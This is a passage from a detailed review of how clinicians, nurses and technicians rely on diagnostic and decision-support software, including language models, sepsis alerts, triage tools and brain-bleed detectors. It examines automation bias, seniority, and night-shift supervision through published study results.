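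In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered a case, saw a language model's answer and then answered again. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. The estimated odds ratio was about 46, but its margin of error runs from 6 to almost 5,900, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because it may have been correct from the start. The physicians rated the biased answers lower, so, like the early radiology residents, they seem to have noticed that something was wrong.

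### What juniors gain, and whether they accept more advice

Researchers who deliberately give doctors wrong advice measure only the harm of relying on software. Meetschen, Salhöfer and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training*, instead tested a commercial product that made its own mistakes. Four radiology residents in Essen, Germany, looked for fractures in 200 X-rays, half of them with the software and half without. Sensitivity rose from 58% to 77% with the software, and specificity (the share of fracture-free images that residents correctly cleared) hardly changed, at 77% and 79%.

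Nearly all of the gain was among the three residents with 4.5 to 18.5 months of training. They found 48%, 57% and 49% of fractures without help and 70%, 78% and 79% with it. The fourth resident, with 24.5 months, already found 81% and improved by one point, but that resident's specificity dropped from 82% to 69%, possibly from accepting some of the software's false alarms. The margins of error overlap, though, and one resident can't represent a level of experience, particularly when the most senior has trained for only two years.

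Cîrlig and colleagues tested whether a commercial program moved residents' readings towards or away from those of experts. Ten residents rated 223 breasts unaided, then rated them again four weeks later with access to their earlier ratings and the program's output. They changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of the 2,230 second readings, moving closer to the experts in 131 and further away in 80. They identified 82.3% of the breasts that the experts had rated as suspicious, up from 72.0%, without raising more false suspicions.

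The residents changed their ratings most often when they were unsure. They changed 27.0% of the ratings they had given a confidence of 2 out of 5, but only 3.6% of those they had given a confidence of 5. That is a sensible way to use a second opinion, but it also means the software had the most influence where residents were least able to check it. In another 325 readings they kept the category and changed only their confidence, nearly always upwards, and for 271 of these they gave trust in the AI as the reason. The residents had layered three-dimensional images that the program had not analysed, so they were often reassured by software that had less information than they did.

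All ten residents had 3 to 12 months' experience in breast imaging, so the study can't compare them with seniors. It also had no second reading without software, so some of the improvement may come from reading the images twice.

Senior doctors sometimes benefit about as much from correct advice as less experienced ones. In the eardrum study, correct advice improved every group's score by 14 to 17 points. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant difference by seniority in how much a language model helped 42 orthopaedic physicians (p = 0.10). But the study was too small to rule out a difference, and it included only intermediate and senior doctors.

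Juniors do not always accept more advice than seniors, either. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four real past patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Software recommended how much intravenous fluid and blood pressure medicine to give. The researchers chose moments when its recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done.

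Twelve clinicians accepted some parts of the advice and rejected others, for example agreeing to give fluid but choosing a larger dose. Seven ignored the advice, three accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two followed at least part of it every time. Those two were attendings, the most senior grade, and so were five of the seven who ignored it. Sivaraman and colleagues saw no link between seniority and these patterns, but some groups were so small that only a very strong link would have shown up.

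This study also can't show who follows *wrong* advice, because nobody knows the best treatment for these patients. A senior doctor who accepts a recommendation may be making a good decision. The Pavia study comes closer to answering the question because half of its predictions were wrong, and agreement tended to rise with experience. Together, these results make it risky to assume that senior doctors will catch errors that juniors miss, which is another reason to show everyone the same warnings.

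### When is it reasonable to defer?

Trainees learn from people who know more than they do, and are usually right to follow their advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary habit of following expert advice.

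Software can now diagnose much more accurately than the doctor using it. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI compared its diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both asked questions and ordered tests before deciding. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

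How much would a physician lose by simply accepting the system's answer? Suppose that the two make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 very hard cases, the results would be:

| | System right | System wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician right | 299 | 61 |
| Physician wrong | 531 | 109 |

A physician who always deferred to the system would be right in 830 cases instead of 360, a gain of 470. One who always knew when to overrule it would be right in 891, a further gain of 61. That 61 is probably an overestimate, because the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be harder than average for the physician too.

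A novice who defers to such a system makes far fewer mistakes, but catches none of the 170 that the system makes. Trying to catch them wouldn't help a novice who can't tell which they are, because overruling the system improves the results only if the user is right more often than the system in the cases they overrule.

Doctors often do less well with an accurate tool than they would by copying its answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance. The fracture software found 93% of fractures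 on its own, while the residents using it found 77%. Its specificity was 77%, the same as the residents' average without it. If the residents had accepted all of its marks, they would have found many more fractures, with no more false alarms than they raised alone.

The case for deferring to a tool is therefore strong when it has proved more accurate than its user on similar cases, but weaker when it depends on the user for information. Simulated cases supply a reliable answer to every question, whereas on a ward the junior doctor has to question and examine the patient. If the doctor doesn't look at the calf of the woman with chest pain, the software won't have the information that it is swollen, and both will be wrong. An accuracy of 83% on simulated cases is a poor guide to how the same system would perform on information gathered by a tired novice, at night and without a senior to check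 it.

The user may also know something that the tool doesn't. Eleven of the 24 intensive care clinicians said they would want to do more at the bedside before settling on a treatment, such as raising the patient's legs to see how the blood pressure responded or using ultrasound. Several considered this information more reliable than anything the software had. Even a first-year doctor can collect it. A junior who has seen the swollen calf has good reason to question a low risk score from software that had no information about it, even if the junior isn't the better diagnostician. The sensible response is usually to enter the finding and run the program again, or to call someone, because one extra fact doesn't make the junior right about everything else.

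Deferring to the tool also works better for one doctor than for a whole department. If everyone accepts its answers, its errors reach patients and nobody learns that it has started to fail. Someone has to keep judging cases independently, and seniority alone is probably not enough to qualify a doctor to do that. In the mammography study, even very experienced readers were wrong more than half of the time when they saw a wrong suggestion before giving their own rating.

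## What changes when nurses and technical assistants use the tool?

Most experiments on wrong advice test one doctor working alone with a tool. Nurses and technical assistants more often work beside the person who decides, or produce the measurements that person relies on. A tool can therefore change who speaks up and what the doctor hears, and counting correct diagnoses may not capture either effect.

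### A simulated crisis in the operating theatre

Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025), in *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, filmed 14 teams in a full-scale simulated operating theatre at a German teaching hospital. Each team had an anaesthetist with five or six years' experience on average and an anaesthetic nurse with nearly ten. The patient was a computer-controlled manikin having an appendix operation. Two minutes after the team took over, it began to develop malignant hyperthermia, a rare, life-threatening reaction to certain anaesthetic gases in people with a genetic defect. The early signs, such as a fast pulse and rising carbon dioxide, can also have many other causes. The team has to stop the gas, switch to another anaesthetic and give the drug dantrolene.

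Seven randomly chosen teams had a touchscreen tool called Cassandra. When someone types or speaks a suspected diagnosis, the screen shows its signs as a row of boxes, the most important first, and lists six alternative diagnoses in order of probability. Green boxes mark signs that are present, grey boxes mark signs that are absent, and blue boxes mark signs the team has to check for. Cassandra was a prototype, and a researcher in the next room updated the boxes by hand to match the manikin, so the experiment can't show how teams would handle wrong advice.

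| | With Cassandra | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time from first deterioration to ordering dantrolene | 545 seconds | 519 seconds |
| Standard deviation of those times | 173 seconds | 284 seconds |
| Nurses' workload rating (lower is easier) | 7.7 | 10.7 |
| Anaesthetists' workload rating | 9.9 | 11.5 |

The researchers had expected Cassandra to make teams faster. The 26-second difference was not significant, but with only seven teams on each side and widely varying times, the tool could plausibly have made teams anywhere from four minutes faster to five minutes slower. Only the nurses' workload differed significantly, mainly because they felt less frustration and effort.

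Nurses who used the tool, Cassandra, offered opinions more often, though the anaesthetists still led. In recordings of teams without it, the anaesthetist often phoned a senior doctor to set out the case, while the nurse heard one side of the conversation and took no part. In five of six such teams, the call didn't influence the diagnosis because the anaesthetist had already decided. With Cassandra, both members of the team looked at the same boxes on the screen. In one team, the nurse typed in the diagnosis while the anaesthetist prepared an infusion. The nurse then read out the signs and confirmed them in the tool.

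One nurse used the screen to persuade an anaesthetist, who was still considering sepsis, to start treatment. The nurse counted the green boxes aloud and compared the total with those for the other diagnoses. The nurse was right, but counting boxes gives a common sign the same weight as a decisive one, and the same argument might have worked for a wrong diagnosis that shared many signs with the right one.

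Teams with Cassandra also reasoned more alike. Most checked the signs in the order shown, and all ordered a blood gas analysis, a test that makes the diagnosis much more reliable. Some teams without the tool never ordered one. Times also varied less among teams with the tool, although the difference in spread was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). A shared routine protects against forgetting a test, but if the list omits something important, every team will probably omit it. Teams with the tool asked the surgeons fewer questions about the operation, which could matter in a crisis with a surgical cause.

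The least welcome change was that teams with Cassandra took longer to turn off the anaesthetic gas, a simple protective step. Many teams without the tool suspected malignant hyperthermia as soon as the carbon dioxide rose and quickly turned off the gas, while teams with Cassandra kept working through the boxes. Committing to a diagnosis that early is risky, but switching to another anaesthetic does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. The main measure did not capture the delay because it measured the time to dantrolene. Wolf and colleagues suggest showing harmless, potentially useful actions beside the signs, so that teams can act before they are certain.

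The researchers used teamwork principles from aviation to judge what was good or bad, because care given to a manikin has no patient outcomes to measure. Each team also used Cassandra only once. After a year with it, nurses might still speak up as much, or the pair might stop looking at the screen together.

### How experience changes nurses' use

Dowding, Randell and colleagues (2009) report in *Experience and Nurses Use of Computerised Decision Support Systems* that nurses who use a tool every day treat it differently over time. They analysed 53 interviews about a telephone service in England where nurses used software to decide how urgently callers needed care. They also drew on 80 observed consultations and 11 interviews from a walk-in centre where software guided the assessment and a clinic where it recommended doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug.

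Nurses said they followed the software closely when they were new, then overrode it more as they gained confidence. In the warfarin clinic, nurses often told patients their new dose before the software had produced one, and treated its answer as confirmation. They also allowed for things the software did not consider, such as missed tablets or a change in diet. At the walk-in centre, some knew the question sequences so well that they hardly read them. One nurse chose answers to get the result they wanted, and called this "almost engineering the answers".

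The experienced nurses still found the software useful for unfamiliar problems and as a check that they had asked everything. One nurse said it prompted them to have a patient skip warfarin doses after a very high blood test result.

The telephone service recruited senior nurses, so many of the "new" nurses had nursing experience but lacked practice in that job and with that software. The interviews therefore give some support to the idea that people need less guidance as they get used to a tool, which was only a prediction in the Australian intensive care interviews. The support is limited because the nurses were describing their own past, and nobody followed them over time or checked whether their overrides were right. Nurses who override the software more often may have become more confident without becoming better judges.

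### When triage software steers the conversation

Nurses may change a patient's answers to fit the software's options. In a recorded call in Murdoch (2016), *Process evaluation for complex interventions in health services research*, a patient phones an English general practice about pain that has moved across her back over several weeks. The software needs one symptom in one place on the day of the call. The patient says the pain is in her buttocks, which is not an option, so the nurse clicks "lower back".

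The nurse then asks whether the pain came on gradually or suddenly. The patient says suddenly, and the nurse clicks "instant". A red marker appears, which means someone should see the patient within an hour. The nurse changes the answer to "gradual", and the urgency drops. When the nurse asks for a pain score, the patient doesn't understand and replies that the pain is still there. The nurse records it as moderate, five to six out of ten.

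The nurse may well have been right that the patient didn't need to be seen within an hour. But the nurse corrected the software by changing the patient's history, so the record now contains an answer the patient didn't give. A doctor reading it later can't tell that the nurse overruled the software, and the developers can't learn that the question produces false alarms. An override button with space for a reason would have kept the nurse's judgement separate from the patient's words.

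This call came from a trial with about 21,000 patients in 42 practices, which compared telephone assessment by nurses using software, telephone assessment by GPs, and usual care. Both kinds of telephone assessment led to more contacts with the practice over 28 days than usual care did. Only 12% of patients in the nurse group had a single contact. Murdoch suggests that nurses struggled to listen and complete the software at the same time, and so often chose the safest option, a face-to-face appointment. This may be part of the reason, but GPs' calls also increased contacts, and they were made without the software.

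Danish evidence is more favourable. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, 24 physicians assessed 1,294 recorded calls to out-of-hours services. They judged that nurses using decision support had seriously underestimated the urgency in 3.7% of calls, against 7.3% for GPs and 6.1% for physicians from other specialities. Nurses overestimated it in 9.1%, significantly more often than GPs did. Callers weren't randomly assigned to these groups, and no nurses worked without the software, so its effect can't be separated from that of nurses' training or habits. Still, one would expect this pattern from cautious software, with fewer missed emergencies but some unnecessary appointments.

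### Sonographers estimating the age of a pregnancy

Technical assistants have taken part in far fewer experiments. In one of the most detailed, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a foetus from ultrasound images of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which nobody is trained to do.

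Each participant judged 65 images in each of three rounds, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first round. In the second, they saw the software's estimate, a range of about two weeks. In the third, they also saw an explanation, which showed highlighted parts of the image beside similar parts of older images whose ages were known.

The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second improvement was not significant. The software's own average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it. Because everyone completed the rounds in the same order, practice may account for some of the gain.

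Results varied widely between participants. With explanations, error fell for six participants, by 0.2 to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by 0.4 to 4.6 days. One participant's estimates fell within the software's range for 49% of images before the explanations and 98% after them, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another participant went from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This second participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

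In both cases, the explanation seems to have worked by changing how much the person followed software that was better at the task. With worse software, the first participant would probably have been the one harmed. But persuasion can't explain every result, since a third participant also improved by 7.1 days while agreeing with the software on only 37% of images.

Age, experience and earlier attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit. The only link was that participants who afterwards said the explanations were helpful tended to have improved. With ten participants, the study could have detected only a very strong predictor. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the explanations may not have matched how sonographers reason. If so, a better format, or training in its use, might reduce the differences without personalised versions.

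Participants' confidence rose slightly in each round, from 3.2 to 3.4 out of 5 overall. Their comfort with using such software in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5.

### A sleep tool designed with a technician

In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks With Explanations*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried to match the system's explanations to users' reasoning from the start. Sleep technicians divide an overnight recording into 30-second segments and label each one as awake, dreaming (REM) sleep or one of three other stages. Doctors use the labels to work out, for example, how long the patient took to fall asleep. Software can label the segments automatically, but a technician still has to review the labels.

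The researchers interviewed ten technicians. The eight who had used automatic programs preferred to delete the results and score everything themselves. Five of the ten said the main barrier was the lack of explanation. They wanted to see whether the software had used the brain-wave patterns in the scoring manual.

One technician then thought aloud while scoring, in weekly sessions over a month, and spent two more months helping to design the screen. This produced a different display for each kind of reasoning:

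- Some patterns point to a stage simply by being present, so the tool draws a box around them.
- Deep sleep depends on whether slow "delta" waves fill more than 20% of the segment, so the tool turns the waves into blocks that a technician can count.
- The boundary between waking and light sleep depends on alpha waves getting weaker, so the tool shows their strength as a surface that rises and falls.

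The first version had a menu where users chose which patterns to display. The technician objected that colleagues would skip it because scoring a segment takes only five to ten seconds, and sometimes just one. The final version automatically shows only the patterns relevant to the stage the software predicts.

The other nine technicians tested it. The scores below, out of 100, combine accuracy across all the sleep stages.

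| Comparison | Score without the new tool | Score with it | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nine; predictions alone | 60.2 | 61.3 | 0.09 |
| Four with under five years' experience; predictions alone | 56.8 | 60.6 | 0.05 |
| All nine, on single segments shown out of sequence; predictions alone | 46.6 | 50.3 | 0.03 |
| All nine; no software | 43.2 | 68.0 | 0.004 |

Most of the benefit came from the predictions, and the explanations added a little. The gain for less experienced technicians is some of the better evidence that explanations help juniors, but it comes from four people and a borderline result. Hwang and colleagues also report a p-value of 0.02 for the novices elsewhere in the paper. They don't report a test of whether novices gained more than seniors. Two seniors found the tool unhelpful. One thought it marked too many patterns, and the other worked too fast to look at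 it.

The software was wrong on 121 of the 392 segments. Explanations made no significant difference to how many of these errors technicians noticed or corrected, and the same was true for novices. One reason may be that the software showed only the patterns that fit the predicted stage. If it wrongly predicts deep sleep, the technician sees blocks marking delta waves but no boxes around the evidence for another stage. This simpler screen suited the technicians' pace but may have made errors harder to catch.

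Some technicians learned where the software made errors. One found that it misclassified the effects of sweat on the recording as delta waves, and began checking every segment labelled as deep sleep for this error. Warning all users about sweat would give newcomers the same advantage.

Technicians also agreed with one another more when they used the tool, scoring 77 out of 100 for agreement compared with 35 without software. But people who accept the same predictions will agree even when the predictions are wrong.

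### Information without the authority to act

Sleep technicians may change a label they think is wrong, but a nurse who receives a sepsis warning usually can't prescribe the antibiotics, and a radiographer whose software marks a bleed can't start treatment. Designers need to work out what these staff can do in the minute after a warning.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes two emergency departments in San Diego where nurses decided whether to pass the model's sepsis alerts on to doctors. The alerts appeared only when a patient's record was open. Nurses open records often, but a doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once and miss an alert. Nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts, and the patients concerned were more likely to receive antibiotics in time.

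This doesn't show that passing on the alert caused the faster treatment. Nurses probably passed on alerts for the patients who looked most ill, and doctors might have treated those patients quickly anyway. The 55% also doesn't show how well nurses chose. Suppose that 20 of every 100 alerts concern patients who really have sepsis. Nurses who picked 55 alerts at random would pass on about 11 of the 20, while nurses with excellent judgement could pass on all 20 and still spare the doctors 45 interruptions.

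*Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* describes a system in which technicians at a central station are the first to review alerts from wearable monitors. They either dismiss each alert or send it to an intensive care nurse working remotely, who can contact the bedside nurse or call the emergency team. Technicians dismissed about half of the alerts. They can therefore stop a warning from reaching someone qualified to treat the patient. Whether this is safe depends on how many of the dismissed alerts were real, which a hospital can find out only by checking a sample of them.

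Other hospitals divide the work differently. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitoring, describes studies in which nurses received alerts on a mobile device while junior doctors still made the treatment decisions. In another study, unanswered alerts went to more senior nurses. Two more studies removed automatic alerts and had nurses review the trends at set times.

When a warning appears, the nurse often has nothing new to tell a doctor. Nurses in a maternity unit had to choose a response to each automatic warning, and *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System (E-MEWS)* reports their responses to 2,643 of them. In 52% of cases, the nurse recorded that a doctor already knew and treatment was under way. In 28%, the nurse recorded an intention to tell a doctor, which does not prove that they did. In another 16%, the nurse recorded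 that the patient had received treatment and was still being monitored.

*Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* reports that staff often fail to escalate even where the rules are clear, but this isn't always a mistake. Some patients have a raised score every day, and others are already receiving all the treatment that doctors consider appropriate. The score can produce more than 35 alerts per 100 patient-days, so doctors would soon become less willing to listen to a nurse who called about every one.

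### When the doctor disagrees

A nurse who calls for help and is refused can accept it, argue, or go to someone else, and each option has drawbacks. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a systematic review, finds that nurses fear looking stupid or being told off for raising a concern, which delays escalation. Some begin to doubt their own judgement after a dismissive response.

Bypassing the patient's doctor is also hard. Hospitals often have a rapid response team that nurses may call directly, but *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* describes nurses who are unsure about doing so before they have spoken to the patient's own doctor. Some doctors resist these calls because they feel the call implies that they can't manage the patient, and others because junior doctors lose a chance to learn. In *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals*, junior doctors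 described a similar reluctance to challenge senior decisions, though one felt freer to raise concerns in intensive care.

Software can strengthen a nurse's position with doctors, who are harder to convince when the nurse's concern is subjective. A score gives both of them something specific to refer to, as the green boxes did in the simulation. *Exploring the role of professional identity in the implementation* (Ackerhans, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 131 studies, in which nurses often felt that decision support gave them more control and backing for their recommendations. Physicians more often saw it as a threat to their autonomy. In one of the studies, wider access to the evidence led to disputes over who controlled medical decisions, and a surgeon wanted rules on which information each profession could see.

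Hiding the evidence from nurses would settle the dispute in the doctors' favour, but it would also remove a check on the doctor. However, if the software is wrong, a nurse who relies on it will argue more firmly for the wrong action, and a doctor who is right may give way. The doctor therefore needs the nurse's own observations as well as the score. Jones and colleagues found that most of the nurses they interviewed in Perth had reasoned carefully about whether to escalate but rarely told the doctor their reasoning. When nurses felt that a call had failed or that the patient was unsafe, they became less accommodating, and some turned to colleagues they knew well. The researchers propose adding a space for the nurse's reasoning to the observation chart.

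A tool could offer the same space when it sends an alert, and record the doctor's answer beside it. It could also state what to do if the nurse still disagrees. The Texas bedside system avoided part of the problem by paging the rapid-response nurse automatically. Without automatic paging, the most useful line on a nurse's screen may be the name and number of the next person to call, with a statement that the nurse may call without the first doctor's agreement. The hospital has to adopt that policy before the software displays it.

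## What happens when no senior colleague is present, as on a night shift?

During the day, a nurse or trainee who doubts the software can usually ask someone more senior in the building. At night, the most senior doctor on the ward may be a trainee whose supervisor is at home, reachable by phone. Patients still need scans, drugs and sometimes surgery, so a trainee's decision often takes effect before anyone more experienced has looked at it.

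### How night cover works

At five teaching hospitals in Toronto, a resident in at least the second year of postgraduate training runs admissions to internal medicine (general adult medicine) from 5 p.m. to 8 a.m. The resident decides who needs attention first, examines the patients and reviews the work of more junior colleagues. An attending is available by phone but not in the hospital. In *Variation in Case Exposure During Internal Medicine Residency*, Lam, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied 143,632 of these admissions and found a median of eight per shift. About 6% of the patients later moved to intensive care, most of them within two days. On average, about one of the sixteen patients a resident admits over two shifts will need intensive care, and the resident has to recognise which one.

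Radiology has a similar arrangement. At the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, one resident covers every kind of scan from 17:00 to 8:00, and residents may start these shifts after the first of their five years of training. The resident writes a preliminary report, the doctor who requested the scan acts on it, and a staff radiologist checks and co-signs it within 24 hours. A radiologist is on call throughout, but a resident who feels confident doesn't have to phone, according to *Towards a benchmark of abdominal CT use during duty shifts* (Mengou, Yakar and colleagues, 2020). *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a British service where residents' provisional reports also guide overnight treatment.

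The Groningen rule depends on residents knowing when they are unsure. A resident who has overlooked a finding has no reason to feel unsure, and so is least likely to phone in some of the cases that most need a second look. Software could make this worse. In several daytime experiments, trainees became more confident with a tool but not more accurate, and a more confident resident would probably phone less.

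Some patients also leave before a radiologist checks their scans. Mengou and colleagues examined 1,761 abdominal CT scans from evening and night shifts between 2005 and 2019, when the number of such scans almost tripled. About 40% of the scans showed nothing relevant to the patient's problem. Roughly a fifth of the patients with these scans left hospital within 24 hours, and that share grew over the period. The researchers did not count how many left before the radiologist's check.

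Junior doctors can also have more authority at night. Hattingh, Michaleff and colleagues (2022), in *Ordering of computed tomography scans for head and cervical spine*, interviewed 21 emergency doctors at two hospitals on Australia's Gold Coast. One registrar explained that a consultant can order a plain CT scan during the day, and a registrar can order one overnight. A tool that suggests next steps based on job title would therefore also have to account for the time of day.

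### How often do seniors correct the reports?

Residents' preliminary reports are usually right. *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents* (Yang, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed abdominal scans that on-call residents had interpreted for 1,132 patients at a hospital in Incheon, South Korea. The final interpretation differed from the resident's in 64 cases (5.6%). In 30 of those cases (2.6% of all patients), the difference concerned something potentially life-threatening, such as active bleeding, a blocked bowel or a ruptured organ.

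The 2.6% understates the risk for the sickest patients, because most of the 1,132 had no such condition to miss. Residents missed or misread the condition in 30 of the 359 patients who did have one, or 8%. They did so in ten of the 52 patients with bowel obstruction, or 19%. In six of those ten cases the resident diagnosed paralytic ileus, in which the bowel stops moving although nothing blocks it. Obstruction was the only independent risk factor in the researchers' statistical model, with odds of an error about 2.5 times as high, but this only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

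Second-year residents made the most errors:

| Year of residency | Cases | Final interpretation differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 187 | 10 (5.3%) |
| Second | 432 | 36 (8.3%) |
| Third | 443 | 15 (3.4%) |
| Fourth | 70 | 3 (4.3%) |

First-year residents did not do worst despite having the least experience, perhaps because they could ask a senior resident for help with difficult cases, as they did in 77 of their 187 cases. Second-years may have stopped asking before they were good enough to manage without help. But they may also have received harder cases, and the first-years' error rate is based on only ten errors.

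In 23 of the 30 serious cases, the resident had not seen the sign on the scan, which is the kind of mistake that software marking suspicious areas is meant to prevent. The delay before the correction also mattered, because 33 of the 64 patients had surgery or another procedure late.

Doctors in Incheon had phoned the resident with a question about each of these patients, so the cases may be harder than an average night's scans. Error rates like these also leave out any error the senior doesn't notice, and seniors who read the resident's report before looking at the images may miss the same errors. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by also checking what surgeons and other doctors later found.

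### Software that looks for bleeding in the brain

*Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative study of AI and night reports because residents had the software's result at some hours and not others. It covers 682 CT scans of adults with head injuries at the university hospital in Poitiers, France. From 8:30 until midnight, the resident and the senior radiologist saw the result immediately. From midnight to 8:30, the resident wrote the preliminary report without it, and a senior added the result to the final report the next morning.

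Two radiologists who had not seen the software's results decided which scans showed a bleed. Over the whole period the software found 87 of 98 bleeds and raised 46 false alarms, so about two in three of its flags were correct. None of the patients whose bleeds it missed needed surgery, and ten of the eleven missed bleeds were in the mildest category on the scale the researchers used.

Of the 164 night-shift scans, 21 showed a bleed. The residents found 18 of these and the software found 19, including two of the three that the residents missed. Mabit and colleagues report that resident and software together would have found 20 of the 21, with only one false alarm.

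No resident worked that way, however. The researchers calculated the combined result afterwards from two separate sets of answers, and it assumes that residents would have accepted every correct flag and rejected every false one. The same answers allow other outcomes, depending on how a resident responds:

| What the resident does | Bleeds found, out of 21 | False alarms, out of 143 clear scans |
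| --- | --- | --- |
| Works alone, as the residents did | 18 | 1 |
| Copies the software | 19 | 6 |
| Reports a bleed if either the resident or the software finds one | 20 | 6 or 7 |
| Reports a bleed only if both find one | 17 | 0 or 1 |
| Accepts the software's correct flags and rejects its false ones | 20 | 1 |

So the same software could have raised the number of bleeds found from 18 to 20 or lowered it to 17. The study shows that the software catches some bleeds that tired or inexperienced residents miss, but not which row of the table describes real residents. The researchers regard hiding the result at night as a strength because it kept automation bias out of the residents' reports, and it is a strength for measuring the residents' own accuracy. But with 21 bleeds, differences of one or two could easily be due to chance.

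Nobody tested the assumption that the residents in Poitiers would reject false flags. It is plausible, because many of the false alarms came from harmless calcium deposits, tumours or streaks in the image, which trained readers often recognise, but a resident new to night shifts has less training.

The daytime scans contain a small hint of the opposite problem, under-reliance on the software. In three of the 518, the final report was wrong even though the resident and the senior both had access to the software's correct result. One report missed a bleed, and two described a bleed that wasn't there. Three cases are too few to establish how often this happens.

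About one in twelve scans for head injury (67 of 819) also had no AI report in the hospital's imaging system. In Poitiers, the software generates a page that reads "no findings" for a clear scan, so an attentive user can tell a clear result from a missing one. If a hospital's software produced no page for clear scans, a resident on a night shift could not tell the two apart.

Mabit and colleagues suggest that pairing residents with AI might let hospitals postpone the senior's review of these scans, which would free seniors for more urgent work. The idea is reasonable given the shortage of radiologists, but it rests on the calculated combination of resident and AI. Postponing the review would also mean that errors the resident and the software share go uncorrected for longer, such as the one of the 21 night-time bleeds that both missed.

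A larger study in Geneva had less favourable results for a different commercial product. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, compared it with residents' preliminary reports on 2,153 emergency head scans, 331 of which showed a bleed. The residents found 96.4% of the bleeds and the software 84%. The software raised 101 false alarms and the residents about eight. The software was particularly weak on old bleeds between the brain and the skull, finding two of eight, while the residents found all of them.

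Nobody in the reading room could see the software's results, so this study can't measure reliance either. But it had enough cases to show what would happen when a resident and the software disagree:

| Disagreement | Approximate number of scans | Who was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software flagged a bleed and the resident saw none | 100 | The software in 6 |
| The resident reported a bleed and the software flagged none | 50 | The resident in 47 |

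If the Geneva residents had always deferred to the software, they would have caught six more bleeds, but missed 47 that they had found and raised about a hundred more false alarms. When they disagreed with it, they were nearly always right. But the six bleeds were half of the 12 they missed. Finding them would have meant rechecking about one scan a day over three months, which is easy if a second look takes a minute but a much bigger burden if it means waking a consultant. Residents may also stop checking carefully when 94 of every 100 such prompts are wrong.

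The Geneva residents were probably a strong group, because they begin emergency work at the end of their second year, after compulsory rotations that include brain CT. The comparison also favours them a little, because the senior who set the correct answer had read the resident's report. However, an experienced radiologist who checked the images marked by the software found no bleed that the seniors had missed. Residents in Geneva cover the emergency scanner day and night, and the study doesn't report night results separately, so the high scores may not hold at night.

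### Inexperience

Night shifts combine inexperience, the lack of a second check, and fatigue under time pressure, and these problems have different remedies. Explanations and teaching might help an inexperienced doctor, but they do little for a competent one who has been awake for twenty hours. Better staffing might help the tired doctor but leave the inexperienced one just as likely to misread a scan.

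In most experiments, less experienced doctors follow wrong advice more often than experienced ones, though the size of the difference varies widely. On-call experience also varies a great deal among doctors of the same grade. Lam and colleagues ranked 793 Toronto residents by how many of the patients they admitted at night went on to intensive care. The share was 2.7% in the lowest quarter, or three or four patients per resident, and 10.2% in the highest, or about fifteen. Some of the gap is chance, but a resident who happened to see few very sick patients is just as unfamiliar with them as one whose hospital sent them elsewhere. Software that treated all second-year residents alike would misjudge how experienced many of them are.

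Inexperience also affects how much a doctor relies on a rule. The Gold Coast doctors used published decision rules, checklists that help decide whether a patient with a head or neck injury needs a CT scan. An intern told Hattingh and colleagues, "I trust the decision rules more than I trust my experience". Consultants had absorbed the same criteria into their ordinary examination and relied more on overall judgement. The intern's approach is sensible for someone with little experience, but the intern also said that junior doctors usually confirm a scan with the consultant first. If that conversation doesn't take place at night, junior doctors have to rely more on the rule, including for patients it was not designed for.

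### No second check

When nobody else is around, it is also less clear whose job it is to respond to an alert. Redwood, Ngwenya and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of a computerized feedback intervention on safety performance by junior doctors*, interviewed 19 junior doctors at a hospital in Birmingham, England. The hospital's electronic prescribing system showed pop-up alerts about abnormal laboratory results, and doctors could "accept" or "ignore" each alert.

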